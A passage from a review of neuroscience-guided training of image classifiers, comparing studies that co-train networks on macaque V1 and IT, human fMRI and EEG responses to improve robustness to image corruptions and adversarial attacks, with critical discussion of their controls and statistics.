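|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Classification only | 49.3% |
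| Oracle | Classification, with lower layers trained on distorted pictures | 52.3% |
| MTL-Oracle | Classification and responses derived from the Oracle | 49.6% |
| MTL-Monkey | Classification and predicted V1 responses | 46.3% |
| MTL-Shuffled | Classification and the same V1 responses, assigned to the wrong pictures | 44.7% |

MTL-Monkey could beat the Baseline just because training on any second task helps. MTL-Shuffled also has a second task, with targets that have the same overall statistics, so a difference between MTL-Monkey and MTL-Shuffled should come from the information about each picture in the responses.

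Co-training directly shapes only the layers up to conv-3-1. The Oracle gives a rough upper limit on how robust a network can become when only those layers are robust. To build it, the researchers first trained a network on an equal mixture of clean and distorted pictures, using the same 14 corruptions that they later used for testing. An extra loss term pulled together the conv-3-1 outputs for differently distorted copies of a picture. The researchers then froze the layers up to conv-3-1, reset the later ones to random values and retrained those on clean pictures only.

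MTL-Oracle tests the transfer method with a teacher known to be robust. The researchers froze the Oracle, fitted a readout from its conv-3-1 layer to the V1 data, and recorded the readout's artificial responses to clean pictures. They then trained a new network to classify clean pictures and predict these responses. It came close to the Oracle's accuracy on most corruptions, although it was not trained on distorted pictures.

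This result is important for the whole approach because it was doubtful whether responses to clean pictures could help a network handle noisy ones. Evidently they can, at least when the teacher is another network. But the Oracle and its student have the same architecture, so computing the same features may well be the easiest way for the student to reproduce the responses. That may not be true when the responses come from a cortex, which is built very differently.

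Later work by some of the same researchers gives reason for caution about transfer in general. *Can Functional Transfer Methods Capture Simple Inductive Biases?* (Nix, Shrinivasan and colleagues, 2022) tested existing methods that train one network to imitate another's outputs or internal responses. The methods failed to transfer even shift equivariance, the property that moving the input moves the representation with it. The paper also proves that matching representational similarities, as Li and colleagues did, cannot guarantee that such a property transfers. A doctoral thesis that Sinz supervised, *Functional Transfer of Generalizing Representations in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), counts co-training on monkey data as a successful transfer of robustness, but also concludes that established methods can't reliably transfer simple invariances between networks.

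### Accuracy on corrupted pictures

Safarani and colleagues tested on 14 of the 15 corruptions in Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, leaving out glass blur because it takes too long to compute. For each corruption $c$, they averaged accuracy over five severity levels and five random starts, divided by the Baseline's average, and then took the mean of the 14 ratios:

$$\text{robustness score} = \frac{1}{14}\sum_{c=1}^{14} \frac{\bar{A}_c^{\,\text{network}}}{\bar{A}_c^{\,\text{Baseline}}}$$

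MTL-Monkey beat the Baseline on nine of the 14 corruptions. Its gains were in the noise, blur and digital groups, with none for weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness). It did best on pixelated pictures and worst on pictures with reduced contrast, though both belong to the digital group. Laugros and colleagues had found a similar pattern after PGD training, which helped with noise and blur but hurt with reduced contrast. Safarani and colleagues note that an earlier network with a first stage hand-designed to imitate V1 was also weaker on weather corruptions, and they take this agreement as support for their results.

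With three random starts per network, MTL-Monkey's robustness score was 118%, compared with 98% for MTL-Shuffled and, by definition, 100% for the Baseline. If the Baseline labelled 20% of the pictures correctly under some corruption, a ratio of 118% would mean labelling 23.6% correctly. Because the score is based on ratios, small gains on hard corruptions can raise it a lot. No network got more than a few percent right under defocus blur, and going from 1% to 1.5% there adds as much to the score as going from 40% to 60% under changed brightness. The pattern of improvement across corruptions is therefore easier to trust than the single percentage.

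In the same comparison, a network co-trained on the real recorded responses scored 109%. These responses never passed through the Monkey Predictor, so the predictor's biases can't explain this half of the gain. Safarani and colleagues attribute the other half to the predicted responses being denoised and covering more pictures, which were also the ones in the classification task. They did not separate these effects or report results for a shuffled version of the real recordings.

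Shuffling removed the benefit in the macaque study. In the mouse study, shuffled similarities had given about half of the gain against attacks, and Guo and colleagues also found some gain with shuffled scalp recordings. The macaque study's shuffled control is less decisive than it looks, partly because MTL-Shuffled lost proportionally less accuracy to corruption than the Baseline did. It had the lowest accuracy on clean pictures, about 91% of the Baseline's, but reached 98% of the Baseline's accuracy on corrupted ones. This doesn't make it a better classifier, and MTL-Monkey's advantage by the same measure is about three times as large.

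The other detail is the learned balance between the tasks. A network trained on responses assigned to the wrong pictures can't predict them unless it memorizes them, so its neural loss and $\sigma_n$ stay high and the neural term gets a low weight. MTL-Monkey can reduce its neural loss, which raises the weight. The two networks therefore probably differed in how strongly the neural term affected training, as well as in whether its targets were informative. Using the same fixed weights in both networks would have avoided the difference in weighting.

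It is also unclear how co-training compares with training on distorted pictures. Even on clean pictures, the Oracle was more accurate than the Baseline, while co-training on V1 data lowered accuracy by three percentage points. Safarani and colleagues acknowledge that augmentation with corruptions is simple and effective, but argue that nobody can anticipate every corruption a network will encounter. That argument is reasonable, and could be tested directly by leaving some corruptions out of the augmentation and checking whether the co-trained network does better on those than the augmented one. The Oracle can't be used for this test because it was trained on all 14 corruptions. In the abstract, the researchers describe their network's robustness as often very close to the Oracle's, but in the results they write this only about MTL-Oracle.

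### Does better V1 prediction go with more robustness?

If V1-like features make the network robust, networks that predict V1 better should be more robust. To test this, Safarani and colleagues varied the ratio of neural to classification batches during co-training. They trained 60 networks, with five random starts at each of 12 ratios from 1:15 to 5:1. They measured how much of the variance in real V1 responses each network explained, then fitted a linear regression that predicted the robustness score from this explained variance and accuracy on clean images.

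Both factors were associated with robustness ($p < 10^{-4}$ for each). The coefficient for V1 prediction was 54.72, so among networks with the same clean accuracy, explaining an additional tenth of the variance was associated with a robustness score about 5.5 points higher. For networks trained on shuffled responses, the coefficient was only 0.26 ($p = 0.034$).

The 210-fold difference between these coefficients is less informative than it seems. A network trained on shuffled responses has no particular reason to predict V1 well at any ratio, so there may be little meaningful variation in V1 prediction for the regression to relate to robustness. The relationship among the MTL-Monkey networks is stronger evidence, but the experimenters varied only the amount of neural training, which could raise V1 prediction and robustness separately. The five networks at each ratio also shared a setting,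 so treating all 60 as independent makes the $p$-values too small. A more convincing experiment would hold the amount of neural training constant and vary how closely the targets match V1 responses, for example by using predictive models of different quality.

### Reconstructing pictures on a limited budget

To find out what had changed inside the network, Safarani and colleagues developed a way to see which parts of a picture conv-3-1 responds to most:

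1. They add noise to a photograph, feed it to the network and store the activity of conv-3-1.
2. They adjust the pixels of another picture until it evokes activity as close as possible to the stored pattern.
3. They cap the total contrast of this second picture, so that it can't simply become a copy of the first.

With a tight cap, the optimization has to put contrast where it affects the layer's activity most. Formally, it minimizes the squared difference in activity, $\lVert f(x) - f(x_0) \rVert^2$, subject to $\lVert x \rVert \leq r$, where $x_0$ is the noisy photograph and $r$ is the budget. Near $x_0$, the picture can be treated as a sum of patterns, and the layer has a sensitivity $\lambda_i$ to each. If a pattern has strength $v_{0,i}$ in the noisy photograph, its strength in the reconstruction is approximately

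$$v_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \gamma}\, v_{0,i}$$

where $\gamma$ grows as the budget shrinks. At $\gamma = 1$, a pattern with sensitivity 9 keeps 90% of its strength, and one with sensitivity 0.1 keeps only 9%. If the layer is sensitive to noise, noise will survive in the reconstruction.

The reconstructions were most informative at a norm budget of 15, roughly a quarter of the norm of a typical picture. The Baseline's reconstructions had noisier backgrounds than those from MTL-Monkey, the Oracle and MTL-Oracle. The two Oracle networks tended to preserve the picture as it was, while MTL-Monkey emphasized edges and object outlines somewhat more. These are judgements by eye. The researchers also used one optimization algorithm for the three co-trained networks and another for the Baseline and the Oracle, which could itself produce visible differences. However, the Oracle and MTL-Oracle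 gave similar pictures under different algorithms, so the choice of algorithm probably isn't the main cause of the differences.

The reconstructions could contain less noise simply because the network is less sensitive to high spatial frequencies, the fine texture of an image. Noise contains a lot of fine detail, so such a network would automatically suppress it. Safarani and colleagues tested this explanation with what they call a spectral control. Any picture can be broken down into waves of different frequencies, each with an amplitude (its contrast) and a phase (which determines where its light and dark bands fall). The control combines the phases of the noisy photograph with the amplitudes of MTL-Monkey's reconstruction. If the network only filtered frequencies, the control and the reconstruction should look alike.

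The control had more background noise and weaker edges than the reconstruction. The reconstruction therefore reflects something beyond a change in how much contrast each frequency gets, such as a preference for waves that line up to form an edge. The researchers conclude that altered frequency sensitivity might still contribute. The control compares how the images look, and does not measure how much of the accuracy gain could come from a shift towards coarser detail.

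### Contrast in salient regions

The emphasis on outlines suggested a link with a theory that V1 helps pick out salient regions, the parts of a scene that attract a viewer's gaze. Safarani and colleagues collected 70 undistorted ImageNet photographs with structured backgrounds and used DeepGaze II, a model that predicts where people look, to map the salient regions of each. They counted the highest-rated pixels as salient, up to 70% of the total predicted saliency.

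They then calculated $\rho$, the share of a picture's squared contrast that lies in the salient region, for the original ($\rho_o$) and for the reconstruction ($\rho_r$), and expressed the change as a fraction of the largest possible increase:

$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{\rho_r - \rho_o}{1 - \rho_o}$$

If the salient region holds 40% of the squared contrast in the original and 55% in the reconstruction, $\bar{\rho}$ is 0.25. At small and medium budgets, MTL-Monkey's reconstructions concentrated more contrast in salient regions than those from the Baseline or the Oracle. In most cases they also exceeded the spectral control's reconstructions, though by a smaller margin. The networks differed less at large budgets, as expected, because every reconstruction approaches the full image.

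Safarani and colleagues stress that this analysis is "purely correlational", so it does not show that attention to salient regions makes the network robust. If it does, MTL-Monkey and the Oracle would be robust for different reasons, since the Oracle lacks this emphasis. Alternatively, the network may just respond more to strong edges. The main object in a photograph is often in sharp focus against a softer background, so a preference for edges would move contrast into the salient region even if the network had learned nothing about saliency. The comparison also leaves out MTL-Shuffled, which would have helped to show whether the emphasis comes from the V1 responses.

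### Attacks and higher visual areas

*Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues, 2022) points out that Safarani and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks. Safarani and colleagues' results therefore can't show whether co-training on V1 responses protects a network in the worst case, since Laugros and colleagues had found that gains on common perturbations don't necessarily carry over to attacks.

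Safarani and colleagues expected that co-training on higher visual areas, perhaps in networks with recurrent connections, would make models more robust to complex distortions. This would require little change to the method, since the same kind of readout can connect a later layer to neurons in V4 or IT.

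## Targets from higher visual areas in macaques and humans

Safarani and colleagues had good reason to expect V4 and IT to help a network more than V1. V1 responses change when an object moves slightly or is lit differently, whereas IT responses depend more on what the object is. A classifier needs a similar tolerance to such changes because it has to give one label to many different pictures.

In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe this geometrically. They treat a neural population's response to a picture as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. The responses to a llama seen from every angle and distance form a continuous surface, which neuroscientists call a manifold. When pictures are represented by their pixels, the manifolds of different objects are badly tangled. In this theory, each stage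 of the ventral stream untangles them a little more, until a flat boundary can separate llamas from everything else. A network that learned the final arrangement should keep a slightly altered picture of a llama on the correct side of the boundary.

However, tolerance to natural changes does not guarantee tolerance to adversarial ones. Shao and colleagues note that researchers once made a similar assumption about artificial networks, until adversarial examples showed that a network can generalize well and still fail on a picture almost identical to one it labels correctly. IT neurons may also be sensitive to perturbations computed to disrupt their responses.

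Matching a late layer could also help regardless of which brain area supplies the target. The gradient of the neural term flows back from the matched layer through all the layers before it, so matching a late layer constrains almost the whole network. In the mouse study, the later layers remained free to amplify small differences. An experiment can show that IT is a better source of targets than V1 only if it separates the effect of the brain area from the effect of the layer.

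Recordings from a brain area also have to be matched to suitable network layers. Jain and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Federer, Xu and colleagues (2020) in which V1 recordings improved a network when they constrained its early layers, but made it worse than the baseline when they constrained its middle or late layers.

### Matching macaque IT

Joel Dapello, Kohitij Kar and colleagues presented the best-known experiment with IT at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2023. They started with a version of CORnet-S that had already been trained to classify ImageNet pictures. CORnet-S is a recurrent network whose blocks are meant to correspond to V1, V2, V4 and IT. They then trained it to classify images while making the activity of its IT block resemble recordings from macaque IT. According to Jain and colleagues, the monkeys had viewed artificially generated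 pictures of single objects on plain backgrounds, from ten categories such as bears, elephants and faces.

Dapello and colleagues measured the resemblance with centered kernel alignment (CKA). Like the method in the mouse study, CKA compares two tables of similarities between pictures. Let $X$ hold the network's outputs, with one row per picture and one column per unit, and let $Y$ hold the neural responses to the same pictures. Subtract each column's average, then take the dot products between rows to get one table for the network and one for the brain. In its common linear form, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables:

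$$K = XX^\top, \qquad L = YY^\top, \qquad \text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

It is 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. Multiplying all the network's outputs by the same number or rotating the space they lie in doesn't change it, but stretching a single feature does.

Suppose a monkey sees two bears and two faces, and a neuron's response is 1 above its average for each bear and 1 below for each face. One feature of the network responds the same way. A second feature is 1 above its average for the brighter picture of each pair and 1 below for the darker one. CKA between the network and the neuron is then 0.71. Halving the second feature's responses raises CKA to 0.97, and doubling them lowers it to 0.24. The network can therefore improve its score by suppressing anything that varies strongly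 in its outputs but not in IT.

Weak features barely affect CKA. A second feature that is a fifth as strong as the first lowers it by less than 0.001. An adversarial perturbation could exploit a feature that varies little across ordinary pictures, and a loss based on CKA would do almost nothing directly to remove that feature.

*When computer vision works more like a brain*, an MIT News article from the researchers' own university, reports that the aligned network's IT block matched IT recordings better than the IT block of a similarly sized network trained without neural data. It was also a better match for a monkey whose recordings were not used in training, including for that monkey's responses to new images. This matters because a network can fit its training recordings without learning anything general about IT.

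The aligned network also labelled more images correctly under adversarial attack, and it more often got the same images right and wrong as people do. Guo and colleagues specify that the attacks were white-box. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* also reports gains in robustness and agreement with human behaviour. Stronger attacks still fooled the network.

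The comparison that MIT News describes does not show how much of the gain came from the content of the IT responses, since an extra objective on a late layer might have helped whatever data it used. The agreement with human behaviour makes it somewhat less likely that the whole gain came from such a generic effect, because there is no obvious reason why arbitrary regularization would make a network's mistakes more like human ones.

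### Three areas and three losses

DiCarlo, who led the MIT team, suggested that a next step would be to align several stages of a network at once. Jain and colleagues did this in *Monkey upload*, with recordings from V1, V4 and IT. They expected constraining all three stages to work better than constraining any one.

Jain and colleagues trained CORnet-Z, the smallest member of the CORnet family, to classify CIFAR-100 images. Their V1 data covered 7,250 images and 166 neurons from two macaques. For the later areas, they had responses to 3,200 images from 88 recording sites in V4 and 168 in IT. They trained directly on these small datasets, whereas Safarani and colleagues used a predictive model to supply responses to 100,000 pictures. Jain and colleagues mention such a model as a possible improvement.

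Each aligned block had its own pair of small networks, one to process the block's output and the other to process the recorded responses. Each network had three layers of 1,024 units and produced ten numbers. Jain and colleagues tried three losses for comparing the two sets of numbers.

**Deep canonical correlation analysis (DCCA).** Ordinary canonical correlation analysis takes two sets of measurements, $x$ and $y$, and looks for the weighted sum of each that makes the two sums correlate as strongly as possible:

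$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,b} \; \text{corr}(a^\top x, \, b^\top y)$$

It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The deep version, DCCA, first transforms both sets with neural networks. The loss is minus the sum of the correlations, so training increases them. Stretching or mixing the ten numbers on either side does not change the correlations, because the weights $a$ and $b$ can undo it. Pirlot and colleagues had used DCCA with V1 recordings and reported larger gains than earlier methods.

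**InfoNCE.** This loss turns alignment into a matching game. For each picture, the network's representation $z_i$ should be closer to the brain's response to the same picture, $z_j$, than to the other representations in the batch:

$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between candidates. Jain and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.5. With four candidates equally similar to $z_i$, the loss is 1.39. If the correct one has a similarity of 0.8 and the other three have 0, the loss falls to 0.47.

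**VICReg.** The name stands for variance-invariance-covariance regularization, after its three terms:

$$L_{\text{VICReg}} = \alpha\, s(Z, Z') + \mu\,[v(Z) + v(Z')] + \nu\,[c(Z) + c(Z')]$$

The first term, $s$, is the average squared distance between the network's ten numbers for a picture and the brain's ten numbers for it. Minimizing this term alone could produce a useless solution in which both sides give the same output for every picture. The variance term prevents this by penalizing any of the ten numbers whose standard deviation across pictures falls below a target. The covariance term penalizes duplication among the numbers on each side. It is the sum of the squared covariances between different numbers on the same side, divided by ten. Jain and colleagues gave the three terms weights of 2, 2 and 1.

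All three losses constrain the block itself rather loosely. A three-layer network can do a lot of computation, so the ten numbers could agree with the brain's even if the block's own output was not organized much like the brain's. Jain and colleagues also used all the neural data for training, so they have no measurement of how well the alignment carried over to pictures outside the recordings. MIT News reports that it did carry over for Dapello and colleagues' network.

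### Results on 19 corruptions

Jain and colleagues trained each kind of network for 500 epochs, or passes through the training pictures, from ten random seeds. An aligned network and its baseline started from the same weights and saw the pictures in the same order, so the researchers could compare them in pairs. They chose the strength of each alignment term by accuracy on clean validation pictures, then tested on 19 corruptions at five severities and corrected the significance tests for the number of corruptions. Safarani and colleagues used a less strict test, comparing averages, when they counted nine improved corruptions out of 14.

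| Loss and areas | Corruptions with a significant gain | Average robustness after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| DCCA, V1 only | None | – |
| DCCA, V4 only | None | – |
| DCCA, IT only | Pixelation, JPEG compression | – |
| DCCA, all three areas | None | Lower (p = 0.0003) |
| InfoNCE, all three areas | Contrast | Unchanged |
| VICReg, all three areas | Contrast, saturation, fog, frost | Lower (p = 0.01) |

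The abstract reports that InfoNCE brought improvements on two corruptions, but the results section reports only one, on contrast. VICReg improved significantly on four corruptions. It often scored higher than the baseline on the others too, but none of those differences was significant even before the correction.

The experiment offers only weak support for the idea that later areas transfer more. With DCCA, IT was the only area that helped, and only on two of 19 corruptions. Adding V1 and V4 removed those gains, contrary to what the researchers expected. Jain and colleagues tested single areas only with DCCA, and compared the three losses only with all three areas aligned. Their best result, with VICReg, could therefore come mostly from IT, mostly from V1 or from the combination.

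They rank the losses by how many corruptions each improved significantly, but did not test the losses against each other. One loss can therefore rank above another that performs almost equally well but just misses the significance threshold. The results are also stronger evidence that an effect exists than that it is large. For the contrast corruption, the average gain with VICReg was about 2.3 times the standard deviation of the gain across seeds, which shows that the gain was very consistent but not that it was large.

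IT alignment with DCCA improved robustness to pixelation, as Safarani and colleagues' V1 co-training had. VICReg with all three areas improved robustness to fog, frost and contrast changes, where V1 co-training had failed. Later visual areas might supply a tolerance that V1 lacks, but the two studies used different networks, images and losses, any of which could have caused the difference.

The whole comparison used a weak classifier, CORnet-Z, which labelled only about 45% of clean CIFAR-100 pictures correctly. Jain and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to its shallow architecture, but they chose it because its blocks correspond simply to brain areas. A method that helps such a network may not help one that already has much better features. Alignment with all three areas also slowed training from 14 seconds per epoch for the baseline to 77, so a full run took nearly 11 hours instead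 of about two.

### What shuffling did

Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with the neural responses randomly reassigned to pictures. DCCA's scores fell sharply on all 19 corruptions. VICReg did significantly worse on nine, including three of the four on which it had beaten the baseline (contrast, fog and frost). InfoNCE was unaffected.

Correctly paired responses hadn't made the DCCA network more robust than the baseline, so shuffling them must have pushed it below the baseline. The DCCA result is therefore weaker evidence for the importance of the cortical signal than it seems, because it shows that wrong targets can damage a network without showing that correct ones improve it.

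The VICReg result is more convincing because the same network beat both the baseline and its shuffled counterpart on the same corruptions. Shuffling should remove only part of VICReg's effect, because the variance and covariance terms don't depend on which response belongs to which picture and so still encourage varied, non-redundant features. InfoNCE may be an extreme case of this, since it trains the network to tell pictures apart, and arbitrary codes may work about as well for this as real responses.

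### Why the two IT experiments disagree

Jain and colleagues were puzzled that DCCA with all three areas gave no gain when Dapello and colleagues had succeeded with IT alone. They offer three explanations. Dapello and colleagues used CKA instead of DCCA. Their network, CORnet-S, is much deeper than CORnet-Z and came with features learned from ImageNet. Their monkeys saw simple, similar pictures, which may have evoked more consistent responses and so regularized the network more strongly.

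The choice of loss could matter a lot. Strong features in the network that the brain lacks lower CKA, but canonical correlation analysis can ignore them by giving them a weight of zero. Li and colleagues saw the same weakness in training a readout to predict neurons' responses. Jain and colleagues could have tested this explanation most directly by using CKA as the loss for their own network.

There may also be no disagreement. Dapello and colleagues' main result concerns adversarial attacks, while Jain and colleagues measured common corruptions, and Laugros and colleagues had already found that robustness to one need not bring robustness to the other. The two results cannot be compared directly, because Jain and colleagues' networks were not tested against attacks and the accounts of Dapello and colleagues' network include no corruption test.

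### Seven areas of the human brain

Shao and colleagues compared areas more systematically, using fMRI. They used recordings from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which people viewed thousands of photographs of everyday scenes in a scanner with a very strong (7 tesla) magnet. The voxels were 1.8 millimetres wide, so each had less than half the volume of those Fong and colleagues used. The main analysis relies on one participant, who had the cleanest data and saw 9,841 different photographs, most of them three times.

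The researchers divided this person's visual cortex into seven areas. V1 and V2 are the earliest, V4 is intermediate, and the other four lie beyond V4. The ventral-occipital area (VO) responds most strongly to objects, while the posterior parahippocampal cortex (PHC) begins to show a preference for scenes. The lateral-occipital area (LO) overlaps with a region that processes whole shapes, and the temporal-occipital area (TO) lies in front of LO.

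The training had two stages:

1. For each area, a ResNet18 learned to predict the fMRI responses to 8,859 of the photographs. The researchers kept 982 others for testing, and all seven predictors did far better on them than predictors trained on mismatched responses, whose correlation with the real data was close to zero.
2. A second ResNet18 learned to classify ImageNet pictures while a linear output, which the researchers call the neural head, learned to reproduce the frozen predictor's responses to the same pictures.

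The neural head takes the network's last internal representation as input, and the neural term in the loss is the average squared distance between the head's output and the predictor's. The researchers chose 50 ImageNet categories that resembled the contents of the photographs seen in the scanner, because the predictors might not work well on very different pictures. They removed the neural head before testing.

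They trained four networks for comparison. One had no neural head, and another learned to reproduce the outputs of a predictor with random weights. The last two used the trained V1 and TO predictors, but the targets at each step came from pictures other than the one being classified.

### Resistance to attack rises from V1 to TO

Under L∞ PGD attacks, all seven guided networks retained more of their accuracy than the four comparison networks, which did about equally badly. Among the guided networks, those for V1 and V2 were the least robust, and about equally so. Robustness was higher for the V4 network, higher again for the LO, VO and PHC networks, and highest for the TO network. Shao and colleagues call this a hierarchical improvement.

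They plotted the accuracies as curves without listing the values. In one example, an attack with a budget of 0.015 (about 3.8/255) makes the unguided network classify a llama as a Komodo lizard with 99.6% confidence. To summarize robustness, they averaged accuracy at budgets of 0.007, 0.009 and 0.011 (roughly 1.8/255 to 2.8/255). Shao and colleagues described the same pattern again in 2026, using five random seeds per network and budgets from 1/255 to 7/255 on 2,500 test pictures. The networks differed little from seed to seed, so the order does not depend on a single training run.

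The 2024 curves show accuracy under attack as a fraction of each network's accuracy on clean pictures. If brain guidance lowered clean accuracy, as it did in the macaque V1 study, these curves would not show that drop.

Shao and colleagues found much the same order with several other attacks, including FGSM and AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The order also held on CIFAR-100, although the gains were smaller. They also froze the guided networks and trained a language model to write captions from their features. Attacks damaged the captions least when the features came from networks guided by later areas. Captioning did not use the classification layer, so at least some of the robustness must be in the features.

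### Is it the area, or something else about the targets?

The untrained predictor is a control that the mouse study lacked. It tests whether any smooth convolutional target would be enough, and Shao and colleagues found that it would not. This removes some of the doubt left by the mouse experiment, though a predictor could still acquire helpful features by learning about photographs in general while being fitted to the brain data. The 2026 paper instead describes the random control as guidance by unstructured noise, which would be a weaker test because noise carries no information about the picture.

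The shuffled targets gave no benefit either, unlike those in the mouse study. This may be partly because Shao and colleagues paired each picture with changing, unrelated targets. The neural head can best fit such targets by always predicting their average, which it can do without altering the rest of the network.

Some areas also give better recordings than others. Researchers estimate a noise ceiling for each voxel, which is the share of its variation that depends on the picture and could in principle be predicted. In the main participant, the average ceiling was 43% in TO and between 29% and 32% in the other six areas. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that cleaner data may partly explain why TO ranked first. But data quality explains the rest of the order poorly, because LO had the lowest ceiling, 29.3% compared with 31.1% for V1, and still produced a more robust network than V1 did.

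In three more participants, later areas consistently gave larger gains, though the exact order of the areas varied between people. Across all four participants, even where V1 and V2 had cleaner signals than the later areas, they did not give larger gains. Among the later areas, better data tended to go with more robustness, so better recordings might increase the gains.

A harder problem is that all seven areas guided the same layer. This means the rise from V1 to TO can't be due to guiding a better layer, but it puts V1 at a disadvantage. The guided layer comes after a pooling step that averages each feature over the whole picture, which discards most of the information about where things are. V1 responses depend heavily on position, so they are harder to match at that layer than TO responses. Federer and colleagues had also found that V1 data harmed a network when applied at too late a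 layer.

So the rise could mean that later areas contain more robust representations, or only that they match the end of a classifier better. Guiding several layers with each area would distinguish these possibilities. The first explanation would be much stronger if V1 applied to an early layer still gave less protection than TO applied to a late one, and TO also gave more protection than V1 at intermediate layers.

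TO is also not an obvious choice for the top of an object-recognition hierarchy. Shao and colleagues note that it is sensitive to motion and that researchers sometimes call it the human MT+ complex. They included it because it may overlap with the front part of the region that responds to objects, and earlier work links it to three-dimensional shape. The success of training on TO responses is consistent with the broad claim that later areas help more, but it fits less well with the idea that robustness increases along one pathway leading to object identity.

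### How the guided networks differ

Shao and colleagues also measured how quickly each network's loss changes as the picture changes. They searched near a picture for the point where the loss gradient was largest and used the length of that gradient as a measure of roughness. A smaller gradient means a small perturbation can raise the loss less. The guided networks were smoother than the comparison networks, and smoothness mostly increased from early to late areas, although networks guided by V2 were slightly less smooth than those guided by V1.

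Generic regularization, such as weight decay, can also make a network smoother, so the researchers trained five networks with different amounts of weight decay to cover a similar range of smoothness. They then attacked the unguided network and tested all the other networks on the resulting pictures. At similar levels of smoothness, the brain-guided networks labelled more of these pictures correctly than the weight-decay networks did.

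This shows that brain guidance does something other than smooth the network, but not necessarily that it gives better protection. Attacks transfer best between networks with similar representations, and the weight-decay networks had representations very similar to those of the unguided network, while the guided networks' were less similar. Some of the guided networks' advantage may therefore come from differing from the unguided network, on which the attacks were made, and this would not help against a white-box attack.

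The networks also differed in how much they relied on shape. People recognize objects mainly by shape, while standard networks rely heavily on texture. The researchers made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a llama with the texture of broccoli, and counted how often each network chose the shape. The comparison networks mostly chose the texture. Guided networks chose the shape more often, especially those guided by later areas, and the weight-decay networks did not match them. An adversarial perturbation somewhat resembles a subtle disturbance of texture, so relying more on shape could contribute to the guided networks' robustness. The 2026 study found that networks guided by higher areas also rely more on coarse image detail.

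Shao and colleagues revised the paper in 2025 as *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* and tested the geometric theory more directly. They found that the manifolds of object categories become more compact and easier to separate with a flat boundary along the human ventral stream. Guided networks inherited these properties, and how strongly they did so predicted how much robustness they gained. Guiding a network with the manifolds alone produced qualitatively the same increase in robustness from early to late areas.

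This result suggests that a network may not need to reproduce the response to each individual picture. If the arrangement of the categories is enough, a small amount of noisy data could be more useful than the number of voxels or neurons would suggest. But classification training already pushes a network to separate categories, so researchers still need to explain what the brain's arrangement adds to the labels. They could compare the brain-trained network with one trained to form equally compact and separable categories without brain data.

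### Robustness from scalp recordings

Guo and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltage at electrodes on the scalp. EEG is far cheaper than fMRI and resolves changes over hundredths of a second, but each electrode picks up activity from a wide region of the brain. The recordings came from ten people who had viewed 16,540 photographs of 1,654 kinds of object. The researchers trained a ResNet50 both to classify the objects and to predict the signals at 17 electrodes over the back of the head, at 100 moments from just before each picture appeared until 0.8 seconds afterwards.

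They built 24 versions, which differed in the type of network that predicted the EEG and in which of ResNet50's four blocks supplied its input. The best version used the third and fourth blocks together. Its accuracy, averaged over a range of attack budgets, rose by 8.0 percentage points under L2 PGD and 4.4 under L∞ PGD. With the same kind of predictor attached to the fourth block alone, the gains were only 1.9 and 1.2 points. Constraining the last block alone is therefore not always the best choice, which counts against the idea that late targets work merely because their gradients pass through more of the network's layers.

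Versions that predicted the EEG better also tended to be more robust, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.61. The relationship was strongest for signals around 90 to 140 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The networks best predicted signals from electrodes at the back of the head, because these lie over early visual cortex. But robustness was more closely related to how well the networks predicted signals from electrodes slightly further forward, over the boundary between the occipital and parietal lobes. Guo and colleagues conclude that later stages of visual processing contribute more to robustness.

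That agrees with the fMRI results, but it is weaker evidence. The researchers trained networks on all 17 electrodes, rather than training separate networks on early and late ones, and then looked for correlations across versions that also differed in architecture. A version might therefore be both robust and good at predicting responses for reasons unrelated to any particular electrode. Prediction at one of the rearmost electrodes had also reached the limit set by noise. If most versions predict an electrode almost as well as possible, there is little variation to correlate with robustness, even if that electrode's signal is useful.

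Lu, Wang and Golomb (2024) used the same EEG data to align CORnet-S, mainly to improve it as a model of the human brain. Guo and colleagues point out that Lu and colleagues tested its robustness only with FGSM, a weak attack.

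## Whether the gain comes from the cortical signal

Training on brain responses can make a network more robust even if the network learns nothing from the brain. The loss term for brain responses gives the network a second objective and often a second set of photographs to process. It also pushes a layer's outputs towards a certain spread of values and makes the network treat some pictures as more alike than others. If random targets, or targets computed without a brain, bring the same benefit, the gain doesn't come from information in the cortical signal.

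### What each control removes

Experimenters test this by replacing the recorded responses and training again. They usually keep the same responses but shuffle which pictures they are paired with, and there are two ways to do this. Suppose one neuron fires four spikes for pictures A and B and one spike for C and D, and a second neuron does the reverse. If the experimenters shuffle whole response patterns, A may get C's pattern, but every pattern is still (4, 1) or (1, 4), so the shuffle preserves the way the neurons vary together. If they shuffle each neuron separately, patterns that were never recorded can appear, such as (4, 4), and the shuffle preserves only each neuron's own range of responses.

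Random numbers with the same mean and variance as the recordings preserve even less. Pixel similarities and the features of another network do contain information about each picture, but none of it comes from a brain.

If shuffling eliminates a gain, the network needed targets that fit the pictures, but those targets didn't necessarily have to come from neurons, because pixel similarities fit the pictures too. If a gain remains after shuffling, it can't depend on what the neurons signalled about each picture, though it could still depend on the general statistics of their activity.

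### Macaque V1 and ordinary accuracy

Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019; journal version 2020), in *Improved object recognition using neural networks*, compared several replacements of this kind. They used public recordings of 392 V1 neurons in three anaesthetized macaques viewing 270 natural photographs for 100 milliseconds each. For each of ten recording sessions, they computed the cosine similarity between the responses to every pair of photographs, and they averaged the ten resulting matrices. They trained CORnet-Z to classify CIFAR-100 pictures while also training its V1 block to match the average matrix. The neural loss term applied only during the first 10 of 100 epochs, and they kept adjusting its weight to hold the term at a tenth of the classification loss.

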